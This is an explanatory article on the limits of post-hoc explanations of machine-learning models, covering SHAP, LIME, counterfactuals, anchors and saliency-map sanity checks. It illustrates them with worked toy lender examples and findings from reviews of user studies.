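# Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of AI Models: Few Formats, Proxy Understanding and the Effects of Presentation

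## What is a post-hoc explanation?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's behaviour produced after the model is trained, usually by a separate procedure. It can be a list of the inputs that most affected a decision, a heatmap over a photograph, or a sentence about what would have changed the outcome. Models now help decide who gets a loan, a university place or a job interview. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) calls post-hoc explanation of single decisions the most prominent way to learn why a model decided as it did.

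A *model* here is a function that a learning algorithm has fitted to data. It takes in *features*, which are recorded facts about a case, such as a borrower's income or the brightness of a pixel, and returns a *prediction*. Molnar, in *Terminology*, defines a prediction as the model's guess at the target value, so the word covers not only forecasts but also credit scores, diagnoses and labels such as "zebra".

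A model can make accurate predictions for bad reasons. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, gives examples. A whale detector relied on artefacts in the audio files, and a classifier distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Neither flaw lowered the model's score on test data, so someone had to examine what the predictions depended on to find it.

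A toy lender makes the terms concrete. Lender A's model has two features, the number of open loans and whether the applicant pays on time. It gives 40, 30, 20 or 10 points for 0, 1, 2 or 3 open loans and adds 30 points for paying on time:

| | 0 loans | 1 loan | 2 loans | 3 loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays on time | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Does not pay on time | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

All eight combinations are equally common among applicants. One applicant has two open loans, pays on time, and so scores 50.

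### Reading a model and explaining one

Nobody needs a post-hoc explanation of lender A's model, because the model is just the table. Anyone can look up its output for any applicant, or for someone who has not applied yet.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes two things that researchers had been calling "interpretability". *Transparency* is about how the model works, while *post-hoc interpretability* is about what else people can learn from a trained model, often without learning how it works. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time, which Lipton calls simulatability. A weaker form, decomposability, requires each part of the model to have its own meaning, as when one branch of a decision tree collects the patients with diastolic blood pressure over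 150. Transparency can also apply to the training procedure rather than the trained model. For example, people can prove that fitting a linear model ends in a unique solution.

Lender A's model meets the criteria for simulatability and decomposability because it is small. Lipton does not call linear models or decision trees inherently interpretable, since a deep enough tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a coefficient that looks readable can mislead. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy and immunodeficiency.

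The opposite of a transparent model is a *black box*. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) uses the term for both a function too complicated for any human to comprehend and a function that its owner keeps secret. Lender A's model is simple enough to comprehend, but if the lender keeps the table secret, the applicant is about as badly placed as if the model were a neural network with a million parameters.

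Lipton compares post-hoc interpretability to the way people explain their own decisions. Brains are opaque, and people may justify a decision through a different process from the one they used to make it, but the justification can still be informative. Post-hoc explanation is attractive in practice because a company can keep its most accurate model and explain it afterwards. Rudin disputes the premise that accuracy requires an opaque model. US courts use COMPAS, a proprietary program, to estimate the risk that a defendant will be arrested again, and Rudin reports that a three-rule model using only age and number of past crimes is just as accurate. Rudin's argument is strongest when the data are tables of meaningful features. For images, Rudin grants that deep learning brings major gains but argues that some kinds of interpretability can be built into the model without loss of accuracy.

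### The main types of explanation

Most of the methods below are *local*, meaning that they explain one prediction. A *global* explanation describes the model as a whole.

A *feature attribution* gives each feature a number for its influence on the prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defined the standard form, in which the sum of a baseline value and one number per feature approximates the model's output. Two methods of this form are SHAP, which the same paper introduced, and LIME, an older method that fits a simple model (a *surrogate*) to the original model near one case.

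A *saliency map* is a feature attribution shown as a heatmap over an image or a text. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed saliency maps from the derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel, which measures how fast the score for "zebra", for example, changes as that pixel changes slightly. This amounts to approximating the network near that image with a linear function. They kept only the size of the derivative, not its sign, so a bright pixel is an influential one, but the map doesn't show whether brightening that pixel would raise or lower the score.

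*Counterfactual explanations* describe a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) introduced the idea in this form in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a person is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. By their definition, all other variables stay constant and the change is ideally the smallest that brings the new result. They leave open how to measure the size of a change. They also recommend giving several counterfactuals where one would be unhelpful, because the person may be unable to make the smallest change. For lender A's applicant, a counterfactual might be that the score would have been 60 with one open loan instead of two.

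Rules work the other way round, by specifying what could change without affecting the prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, called such a rule an *anchor*. When the rule holds, the model almost always gives the same prediction, whatever the other features are. One of their anchors, for a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, was "no education beyond high school", for which the model almost always predicted no. Another came from a model that answered questions about a photograph. If the question contained the word "What", the answer was "banana" about 95% of the time. An anchor's *precision* is how often the prediction stays the same when the rule holds, and its *coverage* is the share of cases that satisfy the rule. "If the applicant pays on time, the score is at least 40" is an anchor for lender A with perfect precision and a coverage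 of one half. Anchors don't assign a number to each feature, so *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey of attribution methods, treats them as a borderline case.

*Explanation by example* presents other cases. One version, which Lipton traces to work from 1999, reports the cases most similar to the present one in the model's internal representation, much as a doctor might cite earlier patients to support a treatment. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) instead estimates which training examples were most responsible for a prediction. Resembling a case is different from being responsible for its prediction, but a reader who sees a row of similar photographs may not know for which reason they were chosen.

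An *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) curve shows how the prediction for one case changes as one feature varies and the others are held fixed. For lender A's applicant, the curve for open loans runs through 70, 60, 50 and 40. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues devised these curves in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) because the usual global plot shows only their average. They simulated 1,000 cases in which the outcome rose with a feature for about half the cases and fell equally steeply for the rest. The average curve was nearly flat, as though the feature had no effect, while the individual curves formed two groups with opposite slopes.

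### SHAP values for one applicant

Lender A's applicant scored 50, which differs from the average applicant's score. SHAP values divide that difference between the loans and the payment record. The method reveals the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected score, and averages each feature's changes over every order in which the features could be revealed.

The eight scores in the table add up to 320, so the expected score is 40 when we know nothing about the applicant. (The points for having no loans are also 40, by coincidence.) If we know only that the applicant has two loans, the score is equally likely to be 50 or 20, so the expected score is 35. If we know only the payment record, the possible scores are 70, 60, 50 and 40, which average 55. If we know both, the score is 50.

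Revealing the loans first lowers the expected score from 40 to 35 (−5), and revealing the payment record then raises it to 50 (+15). In the other order, the payment record raises the expected score from 40 to 55 (+15), and the loans then lower it to 50 (−5). Averaging the two orders gives −5 for the loans and +15 for the payment record. Adding these to the starting value gives the score: 40 − 5 + 15 = 50.

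In general, for a model with *M* features, the SHAP value of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where *S* runs over all sets of the other features and *v*(*S*) is the expected score when only the features in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features each fraction is one half, so the loans get ½(35 − 40) + ½(50 − 55) = −5.

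Both orders agree here because lender A's points add up. If a missed payment took off more points for people with many loans, the orders would generally disagree and averaging them would matter. Lundberg and Lee's shortcut for additive models like this one is to multiply each feature's weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Each loan takes off 10 points and the average applicant has 1.5 loans, so this applicant's two loans contribute −10 × (2 − 1.5) = −5 points. Paying on time adds 30 points and half of applicants do it, so it contributes 30 × (1 − 0.5) = +15. *Methods Overview*, another chapter of Molnar's textbook, uses the same fact to show that the line between reading a model and explaining it can be blurred, since a little arithmetic on a linear model's coefficients yields Shapley values, which usually count as a post-hoc method.

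The "expected score" can also be defined in more than one way. Lundberg and Lee average the score over applicants who share the known features. Günther and colleagues use another common definition, which fills in the unknown features from the whole population, regardless of the known ones. The two definitions agree for lender A, whose applicants' loans and payment records are unrelated, but they can differ when features are correlated.

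The −5 means that having two loans puts this applicant 5 points below the average applicant, and the +15 means that paying on time puts the applicant 15 points above. Paying on time earns 30 points, but half of all applicants get them, so the average already includes 15. Both SHAP values are relative to a population, so they would change if the population did, even if the applicant and the table stayed the same.

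Lundberg and Lee justify dividing the score in this way with a theorem. They show that only one additive attribution satisfies three conditions: the numbers add up to the prediction, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every setting. The theorem is a good reason to prefer SHAP to other ways of dividing the 10-point difference between 40 and 50, but not a reason to think the applicant wanted to know how that difference is divided.

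### Three limits and three stand-ins

Post-hoc explanations have three main limits. First, they come in few *formats*, where a format combines an explanation type (attributions, counterfactuals, rules) with a medium (a chart, a text, a conversation). Second, they give people knowledge of a simplified stand-in for the model, which people can easily mistake for knowledge of the model itself, a mistake called *proxy understanding*. Third, their presentation changes what readers conclude. The same two numbers, −5 and +15, may leave a different impression when shown as bars rather than in a sentence, or on a wide axis rather than a narrow one.

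Proxy understanding can arise at three places between the model and a claim that somebody understands it.

A post-hoc explanation stands in for the model. Lundberg and Lee argue that a complex model is too hard to understand, so "we must use a simpler *explanation model*" in its place. Rudin concludes that explanations must be wrong, since an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model, and the original would be unnecessary. "Wrong" fits a surrogate that imitates the model imperfectly, to a degree that can be measured, but it fits other types of explanation less well. The counterfactual about lender A's applicant is true, and the SHAP values add up exactly to the score. *Methods Overview* makes a similar distinction, treating counterfactuals as faithful reports of the model's raw predictions and SHAP and LIME as a kind of model on top of the model. But none of these explanations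 includes the rest of the table, so nobody can work out from −5, +15 and a baseline of 40 what an applicant with three loans and a missed payment would score.

Wachter and colleagues would reply that the applicant may not need the table. They judge explanations by whether they help a person understand a particular decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. They argue that none of these aims requires explaining the model's internal logic. For the applicant who wants 60 points, "one loan fewer" is enough, as long as the applicant doesn't mistake it for a full account of how the model works.

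That proviso concerns the next stand-in, the reader's belief, which takes the place of the explanation. Our applicant might think the −5 is the number of points the loans subtract and expect to gain 5 by closing one, when closing one adds 10. The reader may also believe something that the explanation never contained. In an example from *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), a bank's applicant starts making the change that a counterfactual described and assumes it will still be enough when she is two years older, although the counterfactual held her age fixed. Such additions are common. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), every participant tried to read a ranking of features from ICE curves, which don't contain one.

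Finally, researchers use a test score as a proxy for understanding because they cannot inspect a reader's beliefs directly. Ribeiro and colleagues ask whether people can accurately predict what the model will do, but the answer depends heavily on which cases the test includes. Suppose a reader concludes that lender A gives everyone who pays on time a score of about 50. That prediction is within 10 points for every punctual applicant with one, two or three loans, so a test made up of such applicants would give the reader high marks even though the reader has missed the effect of loans entirely. If researchers instead ask whether the explanation was convincing, they measure *plausibility*, how right an explanation seems, rather than *faithfulness*, how well it reflects what the model computes. Lipton warned that anyone who tunes explanations to satisfy people may end up, deliberately or not,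 with misleading ones that sound plausible.

Some tests also leave out the person. To compare anchors with LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues used a simulated user, a program that applied each explanation to new cases and counted how often the resulting prediction matched the model's. Anchors were more precise at every level of coverage. For LIME, however, the researchers had to choose how far from the original case an explanation still applied, and they acknowledged that only experiments with people could show where real readers would set that limit.

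## How many kinds of explanation are in use, and what do they leave out?

Published studies of post-hoc explanation use few types of explanation and few media. Reviewers often count both types and media as "formats", so it's easy to mistake one shortage for the other.

### Counts from two reviews

The clearest figures come from medicine. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 studies in which people, nearly all with medical training, evaluated explanations of a working AI model. Attributions, which the review calls feature importance, appeared in 58 of the studies and were the only type of explanation in 36. Twenty studies described the underlying data to give context, 14 showed examples, 10 gave rules and 8 gave counterfactuals, 6 of them alongside another type.

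The same review reports 68 studies with "a single explanation format", but "format" here means the medium. Of these, 43 used static pictures, 15 used interactive pictures and 10 used text. The other 14 studies in the review combined text with pictures. The review's scheme had no category for speech.

*Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) looked beyond medicine at 146 publications and found a similarly narrow range of media, with 76 coded as visual, 50 as text, 6 as natural language, 3 as audio, 2 as tangible and 1 as video. Heatmaps, bar charts and trend lines were the most common visual formats.

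Attributions are also the largest group in Cappuccio and colleagues' counts across fields, but they don't dominate as they do in medicine. They make up 71 of about 160 uses of any technique: 32 of feature importance, 27 of Shapley values and 12 of saliency masks. The counts look more balanced than they are because the researchers list these three separately, although all are attributions in the sense used here. Feature importance alone is only slightly ahead of "counterfactual/exemplars", which appeared 28 times.

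Cappuccio and colleagues also counted 95 interactive interfaces and 47 static ones. In the healthcare review, people could interact with the explanation in only 17 of 82 studies, even though the review counted a filter or a tooltip as interaction. Part of the difference is probably because Cappuccio and colleagues searched for papers containing "interface" or a word beginning with "interact", which made papers about static charts less likely to turn up.

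### What products use

Both reviews cover academic research, and there is much less evidence about products. *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) reports interviews with 20 designers and other practitioners at IBM. Of the products covered, 68.8% described their data or algorithm, but only 37.5% explained individual decisions. A follow-up, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021), gives the number of products as 16, so those shares would be 11 and 6 products. Some products, including chatbots, offered neither.

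So most of these products had no local explanation of any type. The sample was probably favourable, since the researchers had concentrated on products for high-stakes tasks, where they expected explanation to be more advanced. The figures show that counts of research prototypes are a poor guide to what customers saw in 2020, but they come from one company and can't be used to infer what customers see now.

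### Questions and the types that answer them

A missing type of explanation matters only if it would answer a question people have. To find out what people ask, Liao, Gruen and Miller compiled the XAI (explainable AI) Question Bank, a list of users' questions about AI systems. They first worked out which questions each existing explanation method could answer, then interviewed practitioners at IBM about what users actually asked. The interviews produced 170 questions, 46 of which did not fit the bank's nine categories. Some of those 46 were about how the system would change over time, what its technical terms meant and how other people had fared with it.

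The 2020 and 2021 papers pair questions with explanation types. The table below simplifies that pairing and applies it to lender A's applicant, who has two open loans, pays on time and scored 50.

| Question | Types that answer it | Answer for the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Why this result? | Attribution, rule, similar cases | Loans −5, payment record +15, starting from an average of 40 |
| Why not another result? | Counterfactual, contrast with the other result | Not 60, because there are two open loans instead of one |
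| What if something were different? | ICE curve, tool for trying out inputs | With a missed payment, the score would be 20 |
| How can the result change? | Counterfactual | Closing both loans would give 70 |
| How certain is it? | Error rates, uncertainty estimates | The scores don't show this; the lender would need repayment records |
| How does the model behave overall? | Global attribution, rules, surrogate | Each loan takes off 10 points and paying on time adds 30 |

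Local attribution appears in only one row, the one for "why" questions. The practitioners often ranked these questions at the top and reported them for every product. But people tend to ask why when a result surprises them, and then they often mean "why not the result I expected?" The practitioners had tools for answering "why" but struggled with "why not". One of them, who worked on a tool for managing sales inventory, complained that LIME could attribute a poor sales forecast to a boot cut but couldn't show whether a skinny cut would have done better.

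### How people explain things to each other

That complaint fits a large body of older research. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things in everyday life, and concluded that these explanations are contrastive, selected and social.

A contrastive explanation gives the reason one thing happened instead of another. Miller calls the other thing the *foil*. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) gives the example of someone asking why a classifier did not label a bird a magpie. An attribution to the beak, feathers, wings and feet doesn't help, because magpies have those too. A good answer would mention the magpie's white colouring and larger wingspan.

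SHAP values do have a foil, the average score, but the reader doesn't choose it. They explain why lender A's applicant scored 50 instead of the average, 40. If the applicant expected 70, the 20-point shortfall is due entirely to the two loans. Yet the payment record has the larger SHAP value, +15 against −5 for the loans. Both values are correct, but an applicant who reads them as an answer to "why not 70?" will wrongly focus on the payment record.

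Counterfactual explanations come closer to contrastive explanations but aren't quite the same. According to *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), a counterfactual gives the smallest change to the input that would alter the outcome, while a contrastive explanation describes how two outcomes differ. The two are nearly the same for a yes-or-no decision, but they can differ when a model identifies birds. The smallest change that turns the label into "magpie" might alter only a few pixels and teach people nothing about magpies.

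The philosopher Ruben, cited in *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), doubts that explanations must have a foil and adds that traditional theories of explanation could cope even if this were true. Designers don't need to settle the question, because people often have a foil in mind and knowing it makes explaining easier. *Explainable AI* (2017) points out that someone who explains only the difference between two cases can give a complete answer without knowing every cause.

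Miller calls explanations "selected" because people pick one or two causes out of a possibly infinite number. A list of attributions can be cut down to its largest entries, but these are not necessarily the most useful. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, imagine a rejected loan applicant who receives the 100 most important features according to SHAP, when a counterfactual would have shown that another $200 of income would have been enough for approval.

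Explanations are social in that the explainer adapts them to what the other person already believes. A static heatmap, however, is the same for a radiologist and a patient, and the same whether or not the radiologist has already seen the tumour.

Miller also found that people get more from hearing about causes than about probabilities. The practitioners in Liao and colleagues' study similarly and repeatedly dismissed confidence scores as giving users too little to act on. Methods exist for answering the table's question "how certain is it?", but a bare percentage may not satisfy the person who asked.

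Most of Miller's evidence is about people explaining things to other people. Applying it to AI assumes that people expect the same kind of explanation from a machine. Miller argues that they do, because people assign human-like traits to artificial agents. That is plausible for a chatbot but less obviously true of a risk score in a spreadsheet.

### How far to trust a list of questions

One weakness of the Question Bank is that Liao and colleagues asked designers, rather than users, what users wanted. Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, tested it with 12 art historians, who thought aloud for about 25 minutes each while searching for pictures with an AI system. Without prompting them to ask for explanations, the researchers found 11 kinds of question missing from the bank, including which museum a picture came from, what a button did and who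 had built the system.

Few of those questions need a new explanation type, and a caption or a help page would answer several of them. Sipos and colleagues also had trouble telling some of the bank's existing questions apart, such as "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?"

Such lists also keep growing. The bank had 49 questions, Sipos and colleagues brought it to 60, and *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) lists 112, covering everything from the data to the training process. Paterakis and colleagues, some of whom work for the software vendor JADBio, report critical gaps in the software they surveyed. But any tool will have gaps if the list is long enough, so a low score against a question bank is weak evidence of a problem. The missing "why not" is better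 evidence, because practitioners ran into it in their own products.

### Why attributions are so common

Attributions work with any model, but so do counterfactuals, as Cappuccio and colleagues note, so this can't be why attributions are more popular. Attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP need only the model's inputs and outputs, so a developer can apply them to a neural network or a decision tree. But a method doesn't have to be this general to be widely used. In the healthcare review, SHAP was the most common method, with 17 studies, but the second most common, with 7, was Grad-CAM, which draws saliency maps from the internal layers of a neural network and can't be used on a decision tree.

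The availability of ready-made software may better explain why attributions are so common. The practitioners at IBM said that what they could offer users depended partly on "what's doable given the tools or the algorithms", so availability does affect choices. However, Liao and colleagues' (2021) mapping guide links to free software for anchors, counterfactuals and representative examples as well as for LIME and SHAP, so by then developers could download almost any type. Attributions may have become more common earlier and remained so out of habit, but that is conjecture. SHAP and Wachter and colleagues' paper on counterfactuals both date from 2017, so any head start SHAP had over counterfactuals was in the software rather than the idea.

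It may also matter that researchers can score attributions automatically, for instance by deleting the top-ranked features and measuring how much the prediction changes. This is conjecture too, and not very convincing, because a counterfactual is even easier to check. Anyone with access to the model can enter the changed input and see whether the decision changes.

The research agenda probably explains more. According to Martens and colleagues, much of the field defines feature importance in some new way (the steepest gradient, the largest Shapley value, the largest coefficient in a surrogate) and then builds an algorithm to compute it. The catalogue of methods in Paterakis and colleagues is consistent with this. It has six entries for example-based methods, counting counterfactuals and anchors among them, and more than twenty for local feature-based methods. The comparison is a little unfair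 to example-based methods, because an entry such as "counterfactual explanations" covers many algorithms.

That agenda reflects the methods' intended users. Liao and colleagues (2021) observe that many of the algorithms were meant for engineers checking their own models. An engineer who suspects that a model relies on snow to recognise wolves wants to know which pixels matter, so a saliency map is a reasonable explanation to offer. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) accordingly matches attributions to developers and auditors, and counterfactuals to auditors, to professionals who use a model's output and to the people it affects.

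Yet researchers have mostly tested attributions in medicine on doctors. The 82 healthcare studies involved 116 groups of participants, and the reviewers could identify only 9 groups with knowledge of both medicine and machine learning. (Most studies didn't record what participants knew about machine learning.)

This seems the best-supported account of the four, although Dhar and colleagues' matching is a judgement that not everyone shares, not an experimental result. Cappuccio and colleagues found that researchers tend to prefer SHAP for non-experts, which they attribute to its intuitive charts. Martens and colleagues, however, present a SHAP explanation for a rejected lay applicant as a classic example of an incoherent explanation.

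### Would more formats help?

Presenting explanations in more media wouldn't make up for missing types of explanation. If lender A reads −5 and +15 aloud, a blind applicant can use the explanation but still won't know why the score wasn't 70.

The case for more types of explanation is stronger. Liao and colleagues (2021) worked with a team building a system to predict events such as unplanned hospital admissions. They asked nine doctors and research nurses what they would want to know about the system and collected 54 questions. A single participant asked why a patient was at risk, what change in care might help, which medical conditions the patients in the training data had and why the developers had chosen that algorithm. No single type of explanation answers all of these questions. But the researchers had asked for questions, and people can list things they'd like to know even if the answers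 wouldn't help them.

Users may be less interested in what would happen if an input changed, or how to get a different result, when nobody prompts them. The practitioners in the 2020 interviews could recall only three user questions of this kind, and they ranked the category low. This may be partly because few people ask for a kind of explanation they have never seen. After hearing about features that answer such questions, several practitioners thought they would be useful.

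Every extra explanation also takes up the reader's attention. A designer of a medical imaging system told Liao, Gruen and Miller that more explainability meant less "seamless integration", and that doctors cared most about keeping their workflow uninterrupted. Martens and colleagues warn that detail useful to a developer can overwhelm everyone else, and that several different explanations of one decision can look inconsistent even when all of them are reasonable. Adding explanations also may not correct a misunderstanding, since a dashboard of several explanations has failed to correct readers' misreadings.

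The healthcare review doesn't establish whether several explanation methods work better than one. In 23 of its studies, the system used several methods, but only four studies in the review compared methods with each other.

A system could instead support many types of explanation and show only the one that fits the question. Liao and colleagues propose roughly this in both papers, and it fits Miller's point about selection because the reader does the selecting. It also depends on the reader knowing what to ask. The nine doctors and nurses asked between 3 and 12 questions each, and the one who asked 12 already had extensive experience with AI. Language models now let people ask such questions in their own words, but a patient who has never heard of training data is unlikely to ask whose data it includes.

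## How closely does an explanation match the model?

An explanation can be the right type for a question and still misdescribe the model. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to the original, and anyone can measure how much the two differ.

### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which works in five steps:

1. Describe the case as a list of parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image.
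2. Make many altered copies by removing some of the parts at random.
3. Run the original model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original case.
5. Fit a simple model to the recorded outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few parts. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

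$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here *f* is the original model, *x* the case, *z* an altered copy and *z′* the list of parts the copy still has. *D* is the distance between the copy and the case, and the width *σ* sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω penalizes complexity. For texts, Ribeiro and colleagues ruled out any *g* with more than a fixed number of words.

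In one test of LIME, a classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

Ribeiro and colleagues also described cases where LIME would fail. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of image patches can explain why. If the model's output is strongly non-linear even for inputs close to the case, there may be no faithful weighted sum. They suggested measuring how well the sum fits the model on the altered copies and showing the result to the user.

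### One lender, several slopes

Lender B also scores applicants on open loans and payment record. It gives 25, 15, 20 or 40 points for 0, 1, 2 or 3 open loans and adds 30 for paying on time:

| | 0 loans | 1 loan | 2 loans | 3 loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays on time | 55 | 45 | 50 | 70 |
| Does not pay on time | 25 | 15 | 20 | 40 |

An applicant with two loans who pays on time scores 50, as at lender A. We can explain the part that loans play by fitting a straight line to the points for nearby numbers of loans. A line fitted to 1, 2 and 3 loans has a slope of 12.5, so each extra loan seems to add 12.5 points. A line fitted to all four values has a slope of 5. With LIME's weighting formula, if a case one loan away counts half as much as the applicant's own, a case two loans away counts a sixteenth as much, and the slope is about 9.9. At lender A the slope is −10 whichever cases we choose,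 because lender A's points lie on a line.

The slope can also change sign. For a lender B applicant with one loan, the nearest cases have 0, 1 and 2 loans, and the slope is −2.5.

Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* that LIME's usual settings for tables sort each numerical feature into quarters of the data and record only which quarter a value falls in. Each number of loans would be its own quarter here, so LIME would compare having two loans with having any other number. Two loans earn 20 points and the other numbers earn 26.7 on average, so the coefficient would be about −6.7.

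These figures are all calculated correctly, but each describes a different comparison. A reader who sees only the coefficient can be misled. The line fitted to 1, 2 and 3 loans is at most 5 points off within that range, but it gives an applicant with no loans 0 points instead of 25. Someone with two loans who trusted the line would expect to lose 25 points by closing both, but would gain 5.

### Eight methods that do the same job

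The choice of neighbourhood also matters for methods other than LIME. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) proved that eight popular attribution methods are *local function approximations*, meaning that each finds the linear model that best imitates the original model over some set of nearby cases. The methods differ in which cases count as nearby (the neighbourhood) and in what the linear model must match (the loss). Some match the original model's outputs, while others match its gradient, which is how fast the output changes with each feature.

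| Method | Neighbourhood | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Small random changes added to the features | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Small random changes added to the features | Gradient |
| Vanilla Gradients | The same, with the changes shrinking towards zero | Gradient |
| Integrated Gradients | All features scaled together, from zero to their actual values | Gradient |
| Gradients × Input | The same, but only very close to the actual values | Gradient |
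| LIME | Features switched on or off, weighted by closeness to the case | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP (a way to estimate SHAP values) | Features switched on or off, with weights from the SHAP formula | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Features switched one at a time | Outputs |

Even for a linear model, the eight methods don't all return the same numbers. If the features are continuous, C-LIME, SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients return the model's weights, and the other five return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. If we treat lender A's loans as continuous, the first three methods return −10 and the other five return −20. The −10 is the effect of one more loan, and the −20 is the effect of having two loans instead of none. The earlier SHAP value of −5 is the effect of having two loans instead of the average of 1.5.

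Han and colleagues tested their theory on data about national life expectancy and home-equity credit, explaining 100 predictions from each. To check each method, they altered the features it rated unimportant and measured how much the prediction changed. When they set features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradients × Input did best. When they added random noise, SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best. A benchmark that uses only one kind of alteration therefore favours the methods built on that kind.

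They also proved what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. If *d* is the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all possible inputs, then any linear explanation, however good in its own neighbourhood, has an error of at least *d* in some other neighbourhood. *d* is zero for lender A. For lender B it is 7.5 points, because no straight line comes closer than that to all four loan values. The theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because that other neighbourhood may contain only cases that nobody asks about, but Günther and colleagues have since proved further limits on what such explanations can reveal.

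Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, two ways of drawing saliency maps, don't fit the framework. None of the eight methods suits features that take only discrete values, such as a count of open loans.

### Faithful or merely plausible

An explanation can be plausible, meaning it sounds right, without being faithful to the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the example of a text generator trained on explanations written by people and then attached to a model. Its output will probably sound sensible, but nothing guarantees that it reflects how the model reached its decision. The paper warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences.

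A plausible explanation can be less faithful to the model than an implausible one. "Each extra loan lowers your score" sounds right to most borrowers, but it is false at lender B for anyone with one or two loans. A developer checking lender B's model would learn more from the true statement "A third loan would raise your score", which sounds wrong because it reflects something odd in the model.

A faithful explanation still describes only the model. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) consider scientists who train an accurate model, explain it faithfully and then draw conclusions about nature. Accuracy shows that the model's predictions match what happens, and faithfulness shows that the explanation matches the model. Oh and Jin argue that even perfect accuracy and faithfulness wouldn't show that the model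 reaches its predictions in the same way that nature produces the outcome. They accept explanations as a source of hypotheses, provided that outside theory or experiments support them.

Researchers often skip that last step. Ragodos and colleagues found that 42% of 150 business papers using SHAP or LIME drew conclusions about the data rather than the model. In simulations where the true relationship was linear, the explanations often got even the direction of a feature's effect wrong. Dividing each SHAP value by the difference between the feature's value and its average partly corrected the problem. For lender A's applicant, this turns the SHAP value of −5 into −5 ÷ 0.5 = −10, the true effect of a loan.

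### Testing saliency maps with scrambled networks

It is risky to judge a saliency map, as people often do, by whether it highlights the object in the picture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a model, produced images strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposed two tests. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the saliency maps before and after. The second trains a new network on the same images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a properly trained network. If a map hardly changes in either test, it can't be showing what the network learned.

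Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. It computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which makes cleaner pictures. Its maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised, as did the maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM.

With Integrated Gradients and Gradients × Input, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomized several blocks of the network. But the signs of the pixel values had changed, which someone looking at the pictures would have missed. The rank correlation between the original and new signed maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

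Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images had influenced the outcome. A picture from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, contains only a digit. A trained network should respond to the digit, and an untrained one may too, so similar maps don't prove that the method is insensitive to the network. They therefore built tasks in which only part of the picture mattered. In one, they paired a photograph from one group of classes (an espresso, say) with one from another group (a baboon), and only the first group determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed the test, highlighting the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the untrained one.

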